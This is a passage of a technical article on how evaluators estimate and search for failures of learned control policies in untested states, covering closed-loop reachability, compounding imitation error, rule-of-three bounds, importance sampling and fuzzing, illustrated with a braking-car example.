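# Evaluating reachable but untested states of learned control policies

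## What are reachable but untested states?

A learned control policy is a neural network that controls something, such as a car, an aircraft, a robot arm, or a video game character. At every moment, the network takes in measurements and outputs a command, using a rule learned from data rather than written by a programmer. Before anyone relies on such a system, its makers run it many times, in simulation or on the real machine, and count the failures. These runs cover only some of the situations the system can get into. The rest are its reachable but untested states, and the system can fail in them even if it never failed in testing.

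More testing narrows this gap but cannot close it, because distance, speed and angle vary continuously and can combine in infinitely many ways. Evaluators therefore have to reason about situations they have never observed. The methods they use come from statistics, control theory and formal verification (the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs), and these methods share a few definitions.

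### The closed loop

The *plant* is the thing being controlled, along with the physical laws that govern it. The *policy*, written π, maps observations to actions. The *state*, x, is the set of variables that determine what happens next, given the policy and any disturbances. For a car approaching an obstacle, distance and speed may be enough. An *observation* is the sensors' measurement of the state. *The Constitutional Controller* (2025) models it in the usual way, as a function of the state plus noise. A *disturbance*, d, is anything outside the policy's control that affects the plant or its sensors, such as wind, delay, noise or another driver.

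When policy and plant run together, they form a *closed loop*:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), d(t))

Here f is the plant's law of motion. The policy computes a command from the current state, the plant and the disturbance d(t) turn that command into the next state, and the policy then acts on that new state. The notation π(x(t)) is shorthand, since a real policy receives an observation rather than the state itself. Sensor error is therefore treated as part of d(t).

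A robot's state can include the data its software is using, as well as its position and velocity. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a Stanford textbook, describes a drone whose flight controller runs about 200 times a second, while its route planner runs about 10 times a second and its map refreshes about twice a second. The planner may be working from a map that is half a second old, so the map's contents also affect what the drone does next and belong in the state.

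The operating conditions are the allowed starting states and the allowed disturbances. For fixed operating conditions, the *reachable set* R contains every state that the closed loop can enter from an allowed start under an allowed sequence of disturbances. T is the set of states that at least one test run, or *rollout*, entered. The *untested region* is R minus T.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compute the reachable states one step at a time in *Closing the Loop*. Their next-state function returns a set of successors, one for each admissible perturbation. They apply it to all the starting states, then to all the resulting states, and repeat this up to a time limit. They call the system safe if it reaches a goal region from every starting state and no set along the way contains an unsafe state. The second condition means that R contains no failures up to the time limit.

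A finite number of rollouts visits only a small part of a continuous state space. An evaluator who calls a region "covered" is therefore assuming that the policy behaves similarly in neighbouring states, which needs its own justification.

### A car that always brakes

A car approaches a stopped obstacle. Its policy is as simple as a policy can be: it always brakes at 4 m/s². The state is the distance s to the obstacle and the speed v, and with a time step Δ the plant moves as follows until the car stops or hits something:

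s(t+1) = s(t) − v(t)·Δ + ½·b(t)·Δ²

v(t+1) = v(t) − b(t)·Δ

The deceleration b(t) is 4 m/s² when the brakes respond and zero while they do not. Whether they respond is the disturbance.

The tests start 60 to 100 m away, at 10 to 20 m/s, with no delay. A car moving at v m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs v²/8 metres to stop, or 50 m at 20 m/s. Even the hardest test, 60 m away at 20 m/s, ends with 10 m to spare, and every test passes.

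Suppose that in use the brakes sometimes respond up to 0.75 s late. A car that starts 60 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s can then travel 15 m before it slows, which puts it 45 m away and still moving at 20 m/s. No test entered that state. The test car that started 60 m away at 20 m/s braked from the start and had slowed to 16.7 m/s by the 45 m mark, and every other test car was even slower there. From 45 m and 20 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² leaves v² = 400 − 2·4·45 = 40 at the obstacle, so the car hits it at about 6.3 m/s.

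The same arithmetic gives the shape of the untested region. Suppose, generously, that T contains every state that a delay-free run from the starting range could enter. At any distance s between 10 and 60 m, the highest speed v in T then satisfies v² = 8(s − 10). The car collides only if v² exceeds 8s. The states in the band between these two curves are therefore untested but harmless, while the car cannot stop in time from any state above the band. A half-second delay at top speed and from the shortest starting distance takes the car to the upper edge of the band, so it stops just as it touches the obstacle.

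An evaluator who thought to test delay could still easily miss the collisions. With the full 0.75 s delay in every run, only starts faster than about 19.1 m/s and nearer than 65 m end in a collision. If the evaluator draws starts uniformly from the allowed range, about one run in 180 ends in a collision.

### Four kinds of input

Whether a failure matters depends on how, if at all, the closed loop gets to the input that produces it.

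| Kind of input | Example with the braking car |
|---|---|
| Tested | 80 m away at 15 m/s, where a test began |
| Reachable but rare | A start within 1 m and 0.5 m/s of the hardest corner (60 m, 20 m/s); uniform random draws land there about once in 800 runs |
| Reachable only under a disturbance or an opponent | 45 m away at 20 m/s, after a 0.75 s delay |
| Unreachable | 5 m away at 20 m/s |

An evaluator who keeps sampling will eventually reach rare states, but tests without delay will never reach states that depend on a delay. Even a million more runs without delay would not test the car at 45 m and 20 m/s. An opponent who chooses the disturbances can also cause, in every run, a state that would occur by chance only once in a million runs.

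The state in the last row, 5 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, is unreachable under the stated conditions. At 5 m the car is doing at most 8.9 m/s, and that only after the longest allowed delay. A tester can still place the car in that state in a simulator, where it crashes at 19 m/s. The crash shows how the policy and the brakes behave from that state, but it doesn't predict an accident. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analyze an aircraft collision-avoidance system and likewise count a collision only if a path leads to it from a valid initial state.

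Whether a state is unreachable depends on the operating conditions. If a van can pull out of a driveway 5 m ahead, the state in the last row of the table moves up one row. Dismissing a failure as unreachable is sound only if the list of allowed starts and disturbances, which people write, is right.

### Checking the network by itself

There are two ways to check a policy. An *open-loop* check looks at the network in isolation: given these inputs, does the output have the right property? A *closed-loop* check follows network and plant together over time. (Control engineers also use "open loop" for a controller that acts without measuring the result. The always-braking car is open-loop control in that sense, and an evaluator can still check it in closed loop.)

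For the car, an open-loop requirement could be that the policy commands braking at 4 m/s² for every distance and speed. A one-line proof shows that the policy does this for all of its infinitely many inputs. The car still hits the obstacle, because the requirement doesn't account for the brakes' delay or the distance the car needs to stop. Conversely, a network that commanded acceleration at a distance of 5 m and a speed of 20 m/s would fail the requirement, even though this flaw would never cause a crash under the stated conditions.

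Bak and Tran raise the same objection to much of the work on their aircraft system. A typical property in that literature requires the network to command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. Proving this property doesn't show how the aircraft will respond to the turn or whether the network will withdraw the command a second later. The objection applies well beyond aircraft. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) write in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a rule such as "the test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians" concerns both the vehicle and the pedestrians, so evaluators have to judge them together. A failure is then a whole trajectory rather than a single bad output, which makes the space to search enormous.

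Open-loop checks remain popular because they need much less computation. Akinwande and colleagues note that tools for checking a network in isolation already scale to large networks on graphics processors, while closed-loop tools do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear physics of real autonomous systems. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes a common closed-loop method that unrolls the loop, so each further control step adds another execution of the network to the analysis. An open-loop result can be part of a closed-loop argument but cannot replace one.

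### Why learned policies make the problem sharper

The braking rule is wrong for a car 45 m away at 20 m/s, but anyone can read off what it commands there and work out what would have avoided the crash. Stopping within 45 m takes about 4.4 m/s², so braking slightly harder would have been enough, if the tyres allowed it. With a neural network, it is not obvious what the command will be or whether it is a good one. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good on the states in the training data. On other states, the fitted function still gives an output, but that output may not be sensible.

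The policy's own actions then determine which states come next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) is the classic analysis of this effect. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy the actions of an expert demonstrating a task. Developers usually treated this as ordinary supervised learning, which assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. Ross and Bagnell pointed out that this assumption is false here because the learned policy influences its own future inputs, and that errors can compound as a result.

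*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on the mistakes made by a policy trained to imitate an expert. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε on states that the expert visits. If it only met such states, it would make about εN mistakes in a run of N steps. But a single wrong action can carry the system into states that no demonstration contained, where nothing limits the error rate, and in the worst case every later action is wrong too. The first mistake can happen at any of N steps and can lead to up to N more, so the expected number of mistakes can grow as N²ε.

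With ε at 0.1% and N at 100, independent errors would average 0.1 mistakes per run, while the bound is 10. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example, due to Kääriäinen, in which the learner must use its previous output as its next input. Their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes at these settings, so the quadratic growth is not only the result of a loose bound.

Measuring how well a policy predicts the expert's actions on held-out demonstrations is an open-loop check, and it estimates ε only on the expert's states. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp that leads to observations missing from the training data, and concludes that low imitation error does not guarantee success in closed loop. The gap between open-loop and closed-loop performance can be very large. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), plain imitation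 of one action at a time succeeded in 0.5% of closed-loop runs, averaged over 51 manipulation tasks, and the best of five refinements succeeded in 9.8%.

Not all of that can be attributed to compounding. The N²ε figure is a worst case, and later work has both raised and lowered it. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, the error in use can exceed the training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the plant itself damps out perturbations. That result covers smooth, deterministic policies that learn from demonstrations alone. It does not apply if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the state space, and more complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this exponential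 growth.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested the usual explanation that committing to several actions helps by limiting compounding errors. Compounding did matter in their experiments, but the demonstrators' reliance on memory of earlier events mattered more, because a policy that receives only the last frame or two cannot reproduce it.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger to address this mismatch directly. The developers run the learned policy, ask the expert for the right action in each state it visited, add those answers to the training data, and train again. Under suitable conditions, the expected number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to N. DAgger adds states that the policy's own errors lead to, but only those that some run has entered. If the brakes never respond late during data collection, the state with the car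 45 m away at 20 m/s will be missing from both the training set and the tests.

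## How much do failure-free tests say about states they never visited?

A long series of tests without a failure puts an upper bound on a policy's overall failure rate, as long as its use resembles the tests. It gives almost no information about any particular state that the tests missed. A short calculation shows both, and also how many tests an evaluator needs.

### The rule of three

Suppose an evaluator draws the starting state and disturbances of each rollout at random, always by the same rule. This rule is the *test distribution*. Let p be the probability that a rollout drawn this way fails. If the rollouts are independent, all n of them succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

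(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a policy completes n rollouts without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The limit is 0.3% after 1,000 clean rollouts and about 14% after 20. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 0.3%, fewer than one evaluation in 20 would produce 1,000 clean rollouts. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces the rule's use in medicine back to 1975. Drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

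When some rollouts fail, the same reasoning with the full binomial distribution gives a higher limit. One failure in 1,000 runs raises it from 0.3% to about 0.47%. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) applies a slightly tighter version of the standard binomial bound to robots. This bound requires no knowledge of the network or the physics, and it is just as tight for a policy that takes in camera images as for one with two inputs. It does require independent rollouts under unchanging conditions. Testing until the results look good violates that requirement, as does testing through sunset while the light changes.

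### Regions and shifts

If one rollout in 10,000 enters a region of states, the probability that 10,000 rollouts all miss it is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. Reducing this probability to 5% takes 30,000 rollouts.

The limit on p only weakly restricts how often the policy can fail after entering such a region. If a rollout enters the region with probability w and then fails with probability q, the overall failure rate is at least wq, so q can be at most 3/(nw). For 1,000 clean rollouts and w = 1/10,000, this bound is 30, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 1. The policy could fail every time it enters a region that rollouts reach with probability below 3/n, and the limit on p would still be correct.

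The limit also depends on the test distribution. Suppose the always-braking car has the full 0.75 s delay in one test run out of 100, and no delay in the others. About one delayed run in 180 ends in a collision, so the overall failure rate is one in 18,000, and there is a 95% chance that 1,000 runs will all pass. The evaluator then reports a limit of 0.3%, which is correct for this test distribution. If a bad batch of brake parts later causes the full delay in every run, the failure rate rises to 0.56%, nearly twice the reported limit. If every run also starts 60 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, every run ends in a collision.

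An evaluator who knows the size of the shift can adjust the limit for it. If no situation is more than r times as likely in use as it was in the tests, the limit becomes 3r/n. In the brake example, r is 100, so 1,000 clean runs give a limit of 30%. If the tests never included a delay, r is infinite, and no number of clean runs gives a limit.

Computer scientists often state such results as *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantees, in which the failure rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. The rule of three is the case where δ is 5% and ε is 3/n. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, derive a guarantee of this type for states instead of rollouts. It guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that for at least 99% (say) of the states in a safe set, a system starting there will probably still be in the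 set one step later. They measure the 99% by volume and suggest applying the guarantee again at every step, but acknowledge that it cannot cover every trajectory. Measuring by volume is a weakness because a closed-loop system does not visit states in proportion to their volume. If the policy tends to steer towards the remaining 1%, the system may spend much of its time there.

### Estimating what the tests have not found

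Failure-free runs also provide evidence about whether new kinds of situation remain unseen. If recent runs still turn up new kinds, many more probably remain. The evaluator can sort n observations into kinds and use the *Good-Turing estimate*, f₁/n, for the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind, where f₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once.

This is because, if we remove one observation from the sample, its kind is new relative to the other n − 1 only if it occurred once in the full sample, which is true of f₁ of the n observations.

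Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and ecologists have long used such estimators to judge how many species a survey missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied them to fuzzing, in which a program feeds many generated inputs to the software under test. A "species" can be, for example, a path through the code. If 50 paths were each taken exactly once in a million inputs, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 0.005%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if no input has exposed an error yet, this is also an upper bound on the chance that the next one will, because the error would be a new species.

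The estimate is right on average because its errors cancel over many evaluations, but an evaluator usually has only one. Suppose 10,000 rollouts enter every region several times, except for one region that each rollout has a one in 10,000 chance of entering. There is a 37% chance that the tests miss this region, in which case f₁ and the estimate are both zero even though the region remains unseen. There is also a 37% chance that exactly one rollout enters it, which makes the estimate one in 10,000 even though nothing remains unseen.

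Distances and speeds are continuous, unlike software paths, so the evaluator of a control policy has to divide the state space into cells. If the cells are very small, every rollout counts as new and the estimate stays near 1, but large cells can contain failures even after the tests have visited them. For example, a cell covering 40 to 50 m and 15 to 25 m/s would count as seen once the braking car had passed through it at 45 m and 16.7 m/s, although at 45 m and 20 m/s the car can no longer stop.

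### Why rare failures take so many tests

Aviation engineers ran into the sample-size problem early because their safety targets were strict. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. At that rate, the system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so seeing a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

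They also examined a popular shortcut, in which developers record how the failure rate falls with each bug they fix and extrapolate the trend. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six fixes. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Running tests faster than real time helps only with slow systems. Even if the program received only one input a minute and tests ran 1,000 times faster than real time, finding the last bug would take 42 years.

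Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same arithmetic for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a fatality rate takes 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 fatalities, which at that rate would take about 8.8 billion miles.

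Waymo has almost reached the lower figure of 275 million miles. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that its robotaxis have driven 271 million miles without a human driver. But the lower figure applies only if nobody dies, and a single fatality would raise it to about 435 million. It also applies only if the same policy drove all the miles, whereas developers update their software, and if those miles resemble the ones the cars will drive next.

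Common events are much easier to measure than rare ones. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. That implies roughly 185 crashes instead of about 1,025, a difference far too large to be chance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, using only about 50 million miles of driving. Good results on common crashes make good results on fatal ones more plausible, but the two kinds of crash may have different causes.

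Robot researchers work with far smaller samples. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers on robot policies, most of which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The papers typically used 10 to 20 rollouts per condition, and none reported a confidence interval. If a robot succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 89%. Measuring a success rate to within 5 percentage points takes up to about 380 rollouts, and reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two policies in a paired comparison takes 600 to 1,500.

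*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test for comparing policies that lets an evaluator check the results after every trial and stop once the evidence is strong enough, without producing more false positives. On existing robot data, it needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed sample size. Part of that reduction comes from giving credit for partly completed tasks.

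Arkhangelskiy also found that performance depended on the layout of the test. The robot had to move objects from one container to another, and the evaluators varied where they put the camera and the target container. Nvidia's GR00T model completed 57.8% of the work when both were on the same side of the workspace, but only 35.6% when they were on opposite sides. Thousands of trials with one layout would have given a very precise estimate for that layout, but the estimate would still have been wrong for the other.

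### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* can reduce the number of test runs by testing dangerous states more often than they occur in normal use and then correcting for the oversampling. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski et al., 2026) uses it to check starting states that look safe in a simplified model. The *nominal distribution* μₙ gives the probability of each starting state θ in normal use. The evaluator proceeds as follows.

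1. Search for a failure-prone region F. The evaluator runs simulations, fits a statistical model that predicts which starts fail, and picks most further starts close to the predicted boundary, where the model is uncertain. A flat-sided shape drawn around the predicted failures becomes F.
2. Draw the test runs from a mixture. With probability α a run starts at a random point in F, following the distribution μₛ, and otherwise its start comes from the nominal distribution. The combined distribution is μₚ = αμₛ + (1 − α)μₙ.
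3. Give each failing run the weight w(θ) = μₙ(θ)/μₚ(θ), called the *likelihood ratio*. Runs that succeed count as zero.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of runs, N. The result, Z̄, estimates the failure probability under the nominal distribution.

The weights correct exactly for the biased sampling, so the expected value of Z̄ is the true failure probability. If the evaluator draws a start 50 times as often as the nominal distribution would, a failure from that start counts one-fiftieth as much. Suppose the nominal distribution is uniform, F makes up 1% of it, and α is 0.5. About half of all runs then start in F, where each failure counts about 0.02, while a failure outside F counts 2.

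The weight can never be larger than that, because μₚ is at least (1 − α)μₙ everywhere, which caps the weight at 1/(1 − α). Statisticians call this a *defensive mixture*. Without the nominal share, a failure in a place that the evaluator hardly ever samples could have an enormous weight, and a single run could dominate the estimate. The cap also makes it possible to prove a limit. With confidence 1 − β,

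P(failure) ≤ Z̄ + √(2V̂ ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α))

where V̂ is the sample variance of the weighted results. The middle term gets smaller as the results become more uniform, and the last term is the price of the cap. When no run fails at all, only the last term remains. At 95% confidence and α = 0.5 it is about 17/N, so a clean record supports a much weaker limit here than under the rule of three. The method pays off when the search has found real failures.

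Dietrich and colleagues tried it on two simulated systems. In the first, a car must brake behind another car. The set of supposedly safe starts was based on braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car managed only 3 m/s², so some of those starts led to collisions. The true failure rate, from 100 million ordinary runs, was 0.845%. The gap between the new limit and this rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, while the gap for the ordinary binomial limit shrank only in proportion to 1/√N. That advantage cannot last indefinitely, because for any fixed α below 1 some runs still succeed, so some variance remains and the middle term dominates once there are enough runs.

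The second system was a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables that had to keep its height between 0.92 and 1.5 m after the first second of flight. With a million runs, α = 0.15 and 99.9999% confidence, importance sampling gave a limit of 1.38% on the failure rate, and the binomial method gave 1.43%. The true rate was about 1.37%, so the importance sampling limit was much closer. But failures this common are also easy to count without importance sampling, because a million ordinary runs would contain nearly 14,000 of them.

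The savings matter more when failures are rarer. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, walking over bumps and hollows. Its policy failed in about 3.6 runs out of 10,000. At that rate, ordinary testing takes about 2,800 runs to find one failure, and about 280,000 to find the 100 failures needed to estimate the rate to within about 20%. The team instead trained a small network to predict which terrain would make the robot fail, used it to choose terrain, and estimated the failure rate from about 120,000 weighted runs. By this estimate, further training and a switch between two policies reduced the rate from 3.58 to 1.47 per 10,000.

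They also ran 50 weighted trials with a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. The weights were so uneven that, by the standard formula for effective sample size, the 50 trials were equivalent to about 12 equally weighted ones. The estimated failure rate for the original policy was 11%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 17%.

### When the search misses a failure region

The learned region F in the quadrotor test did not contain all the failures. A search can also miss a whole cluster of them. Suppose the policy always fails in a region that one nominal run in 10,000 enters, and this region lies entirely outside F. Only the runs sampled from the nominal distribution can find it, so importance sampling makes it less likely to be found. The table shows the results for 10,000 runs.

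| Share of runs sent to F (α) | Chance that all runs miss the region | Weight of one failure there | Lowest possible 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary testing) | 37% | 1 | 0.03% |
| 0.15 | 43% | 1.2 | 0.10% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2 | 0.17% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 10 | 0.86% |

The first limit comes from the rule of three and the others from the last term of the formula above. All of them exceed the missed region's contribution of 0.01%, so they remain valid. The estimate Z̄ is less trustworthy because, if all runs miss the region, both Z̄ and the sample variance leave out its failures, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. With α = 1, no run can start in the missed region, so the estimate stays too low however many runs the evaluator adds.

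The Go2 evaluation has a similar problem. At steps where the risk predictor guides the choice of terrain, only 1% of the sampling probability is spread uniformly. Terrain that the predictor wrongly rates as harmless can therefore come up at one-hundredth of its normal frequency. It then gets a weight of 100 for that step, and the weights multiply over the steps of a run. He and colleagues used the same predictor to select training data, to decide which of the two policies should act, and to choose the terrain for the evaluation. If the predictor fails to recognise some dangerous terrain, the robot gets less practice there, the wrong policy may act, and the evaluation seldom includes it.

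The terrain came from a grid of 10,000 bumps and hollows that did not include ice. A fall on ice therefore has zero probability under the nominal distribution, and neither ordinary testing nor importance sampling would count it.

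## Can directed search find failures that random testing misses?

Directed search uses the result of each run to choose the next one. It can find failures that random testing would take far longer to find, as long as runs get steadily worse on the way to a failure. Otherwise, random testing is hard to beat. In a 2026 comparison on two simple simulated tasks, random testing found more failures than four of the five search methods.

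### Turning a requirement into a score

*Falsification* is a search for one rollout that violates a stated requirement. A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close a rollout came to a violation, so evaluators replace it with a *robustness score*, which is positive if the rollout meets the requirement, negative if it violates it, and close to zero for a near miss.

For the braking car, the score can be the smallest distance to the obstacle during the run. If the simulator lets the car carry on through the obstacle, the distance becomes negative in a collision. For a start s metres away at speed v, with a brake delay of τ seconds, the score is the starting distance minus the stopping distance:

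ρ = s − vτ − v²/8

Suppose the search starts at 80 m and 15 m/s with no delay, where the score is 51.9 m. Moving the start to 60 m lowers the score to 31.9 m, raising the speed to 20 m/s lowers it to 10 m, and adding the full 0.75 s delay lowers it to −5 m, which is a collision. The search finds this collision in four runs, but if the evaluator draws all three values uniformly at random, only about one run in 1,600 ends in a collision.

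The car is an easy case because each of these changes lowers the score from any starting point, so the worst run has each one at a limit of its allowed range. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) reports that trying random combinations of extreme values often finds violations of simple requirements quickly.

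A complex requirement's score is calculated from the scores of its simpler parts. "At all times" takes the lowest score over the run, "at some time" takes the highest, and "both A and B" takes the lower of the two. Kötz and colleagues tested a neural network that holds a magnet at a target height above a coil. Their requirement was that if the magnet strays too far from the target, it must return within two seconds and stay there for one second.

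The search fitted a model of the system to a few runs, computed the input with the lowest score in that model, and tried it on the original system. If the predicted violation did not occur, the search added the run to the data and refitted the model. It never needed more than four rounds for this requirement. The inputs it found kept changing the target so quickly that the magnet never settled.

### Looking for the likeliest failure

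The run with the lowest score may be too improbable to matter, so *adaptive stress testing* searches for the most probable failure. It treats the choice of disturbances as a reinforcement-learning problem, in which a learner improves by trial and error to earn more reward. At each step of a run, the learner picks the next disturbance and the closed loop responds.

The reward typically has three parts: the logarithm of each chosen disturbance's probability, a bonus for causing a failure, and a penalty for runs that end far from failure. If the disturbances are independent, the logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so the most probable failing run receives the highest reward.

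Suppose that each extra tenth of a second makes the car's delay a quarter as likely. From 60 m and 20 m/s, a 0.6 s delay already causes a collision. Falsification would favour a 0.7 s delay because its score is lower, while adaptive stress testing would favour the 0.6 s delay because it is four times as likely.

The results of a directed search are only as reliable as the probabilities it assumes. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a learner to steer several ships towards a collision with a ship that runs a collision-avoidance system. Their reward discourages abrupt course changes to keep the other ships' behaviour realistic, but this reflects a designer's judgement of what is plausible rather than a measured frequency.

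A directed search that pursues only violations can produce results of little use to engineers. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of methods for testing self-driving systems, asked practitioners about a search that changes traffic and surroundings to violate whichever requirement is closest to failing. The practitioners found its scenarios hard to interpret and said that pursuing violations alone could produce unrealistic ones.

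### One iteration of a policy fuzzer

A *policy fuzzer* keeps a pool of starting conditions, called seeds, and makes small changes to them. MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the best-known example. It uses the policy's total reward, the quantity that the policy learned to maximise in training, in place of a robustness score. After filling the pool with random seeds, it repeats these steps:

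1. Pick a seed. Seeds whose reward changes a lot after a small nudge are more likely to be picked.
2. Mutate it by making a small random change.
3. Run the policy from the new starting conditions.
4. If the run fails, save it as a result.
5. If it does not fail, add the new seed to the pool if its reward is lower than its parent's or if its path through the state space is unusual. Otherwise, discard it.

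To judge how unusual a path is, MDPFuzz fits two statistical models to earlier runs, one for single states and one for pairs of successive states. It then calculates

d = p(x₀) × Π p(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)/p(xₜ)

where p is the estimated probability density and the product runs over all the steps. A low d means that earlier runs rarely followed such a path.

*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024) tested whether this novelty check helps. Mazouni and Gotlieb found serious bugs in the original code, including one task in which the pool stored the final states of runs instead of their starting states. They rewrote the fuzzer and compared it with a version that keeps a seed only if its reward is lower, using 5,000 tests on each of seven tasks.

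The simpler version, which omits the novelty check, found at least as many failures as the full version on every task, including 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance system and 33% more in a driving simulator. Both versions beat random testing on six of the seven tasks and tied with it on the other. On most tasks, the full version spent more time calculating novelty than running the policy. The team tried 20 other settings, but none made the novelty check worthwhile.

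### Five fuzzers against random testing

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave random testing and five fuzzers 12 hours each on three tasks, and repeated everything five times. They deliberately chose policies that seldom fail:

- In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The policy failed in 1.1% of random tests.
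- In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. The policy failed in 1.6% of random tests.
- In CARLA, a driving simulator, 66 numbers describe the route, the weather and the other vehicles. The policy failed in 7.2% of random tests.

They tested an updated MDPFuzz; QDFuzz, which looks for failures with different behaviour; and CureFuzz, which prioritises situations that a small network predicts badly. G-Model generates tests with a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. SeqDivFuzz stops runs that resemble earlier ones.

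The table shows the average number of distinct failures and, in brackets, the share of runs that produced a failure. The last column shows how many groups Kang and colleagues found when they sorted the CARLA failures by the vehicle's behaviour.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA | Groups in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.9%) | 8,026 (1.8%) | 157 (6.6%) | 6.2 |
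| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.3%) | 11,945 (3.3%) | 291 (15.2%) | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.2%) | 7,330 (5.6%) | 195 (9.0%) | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.5%) | 1,050 (1.0%) | 188 (7.9%) | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.2%) | 1,000 (1.1%) | 140 (6.3%) | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.2%) | 97 (1.3%) | 77 (3.8%) | 8.4 |

Random testing came second on both simple tasks, and on MountainCar it was only 2% behind MDPFuzz. It did well because selecting each run takes almost no time. On BipedalWalker, a QDFuzz run was three times as likely to fail as a random one, but random testing completed more than three times as many runs. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also discard seeds so readily that they ran out within four hours on MountainCar and eight on BipedalWalker.

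In CARLA, 12 hours allowed only about 2,400 random runs, so overhead mattered less and random testing fell to fourth place. MDPFuzz led on average, but its lead is less certain because the standard deviation of its failure count across repeats was more than half the mean. If each run is expensive, as with a real robot, the share of runs that fail matters more than the total number of failures. By that measure, MDPFuzz and QDFuzz beat random testing on all three tasks.

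A fuzzer can also raise its failure count by finding the same problem repeatedly, since two failures counted as distinct if either the seed or the path differed. In CARLA, MDPFuzz's 291 failures formed only two groups, whereas random testing's 157 formed about six. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz's failures formed 16.4 groups and random testing's formed 15.8, while three of the fuzzers found only two. The groups seem meaningful, since in the examples the team inspected, one contained forward falls and another backward falls.

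The methods shared almost no failure-producing seeds, so an evaluator who uses only one fuzzer will miss many of the failures the others would find.

### When the score gives no direction

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) studied policies that fail even less often, in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. It measured how many tests each method needed to find its first failure.

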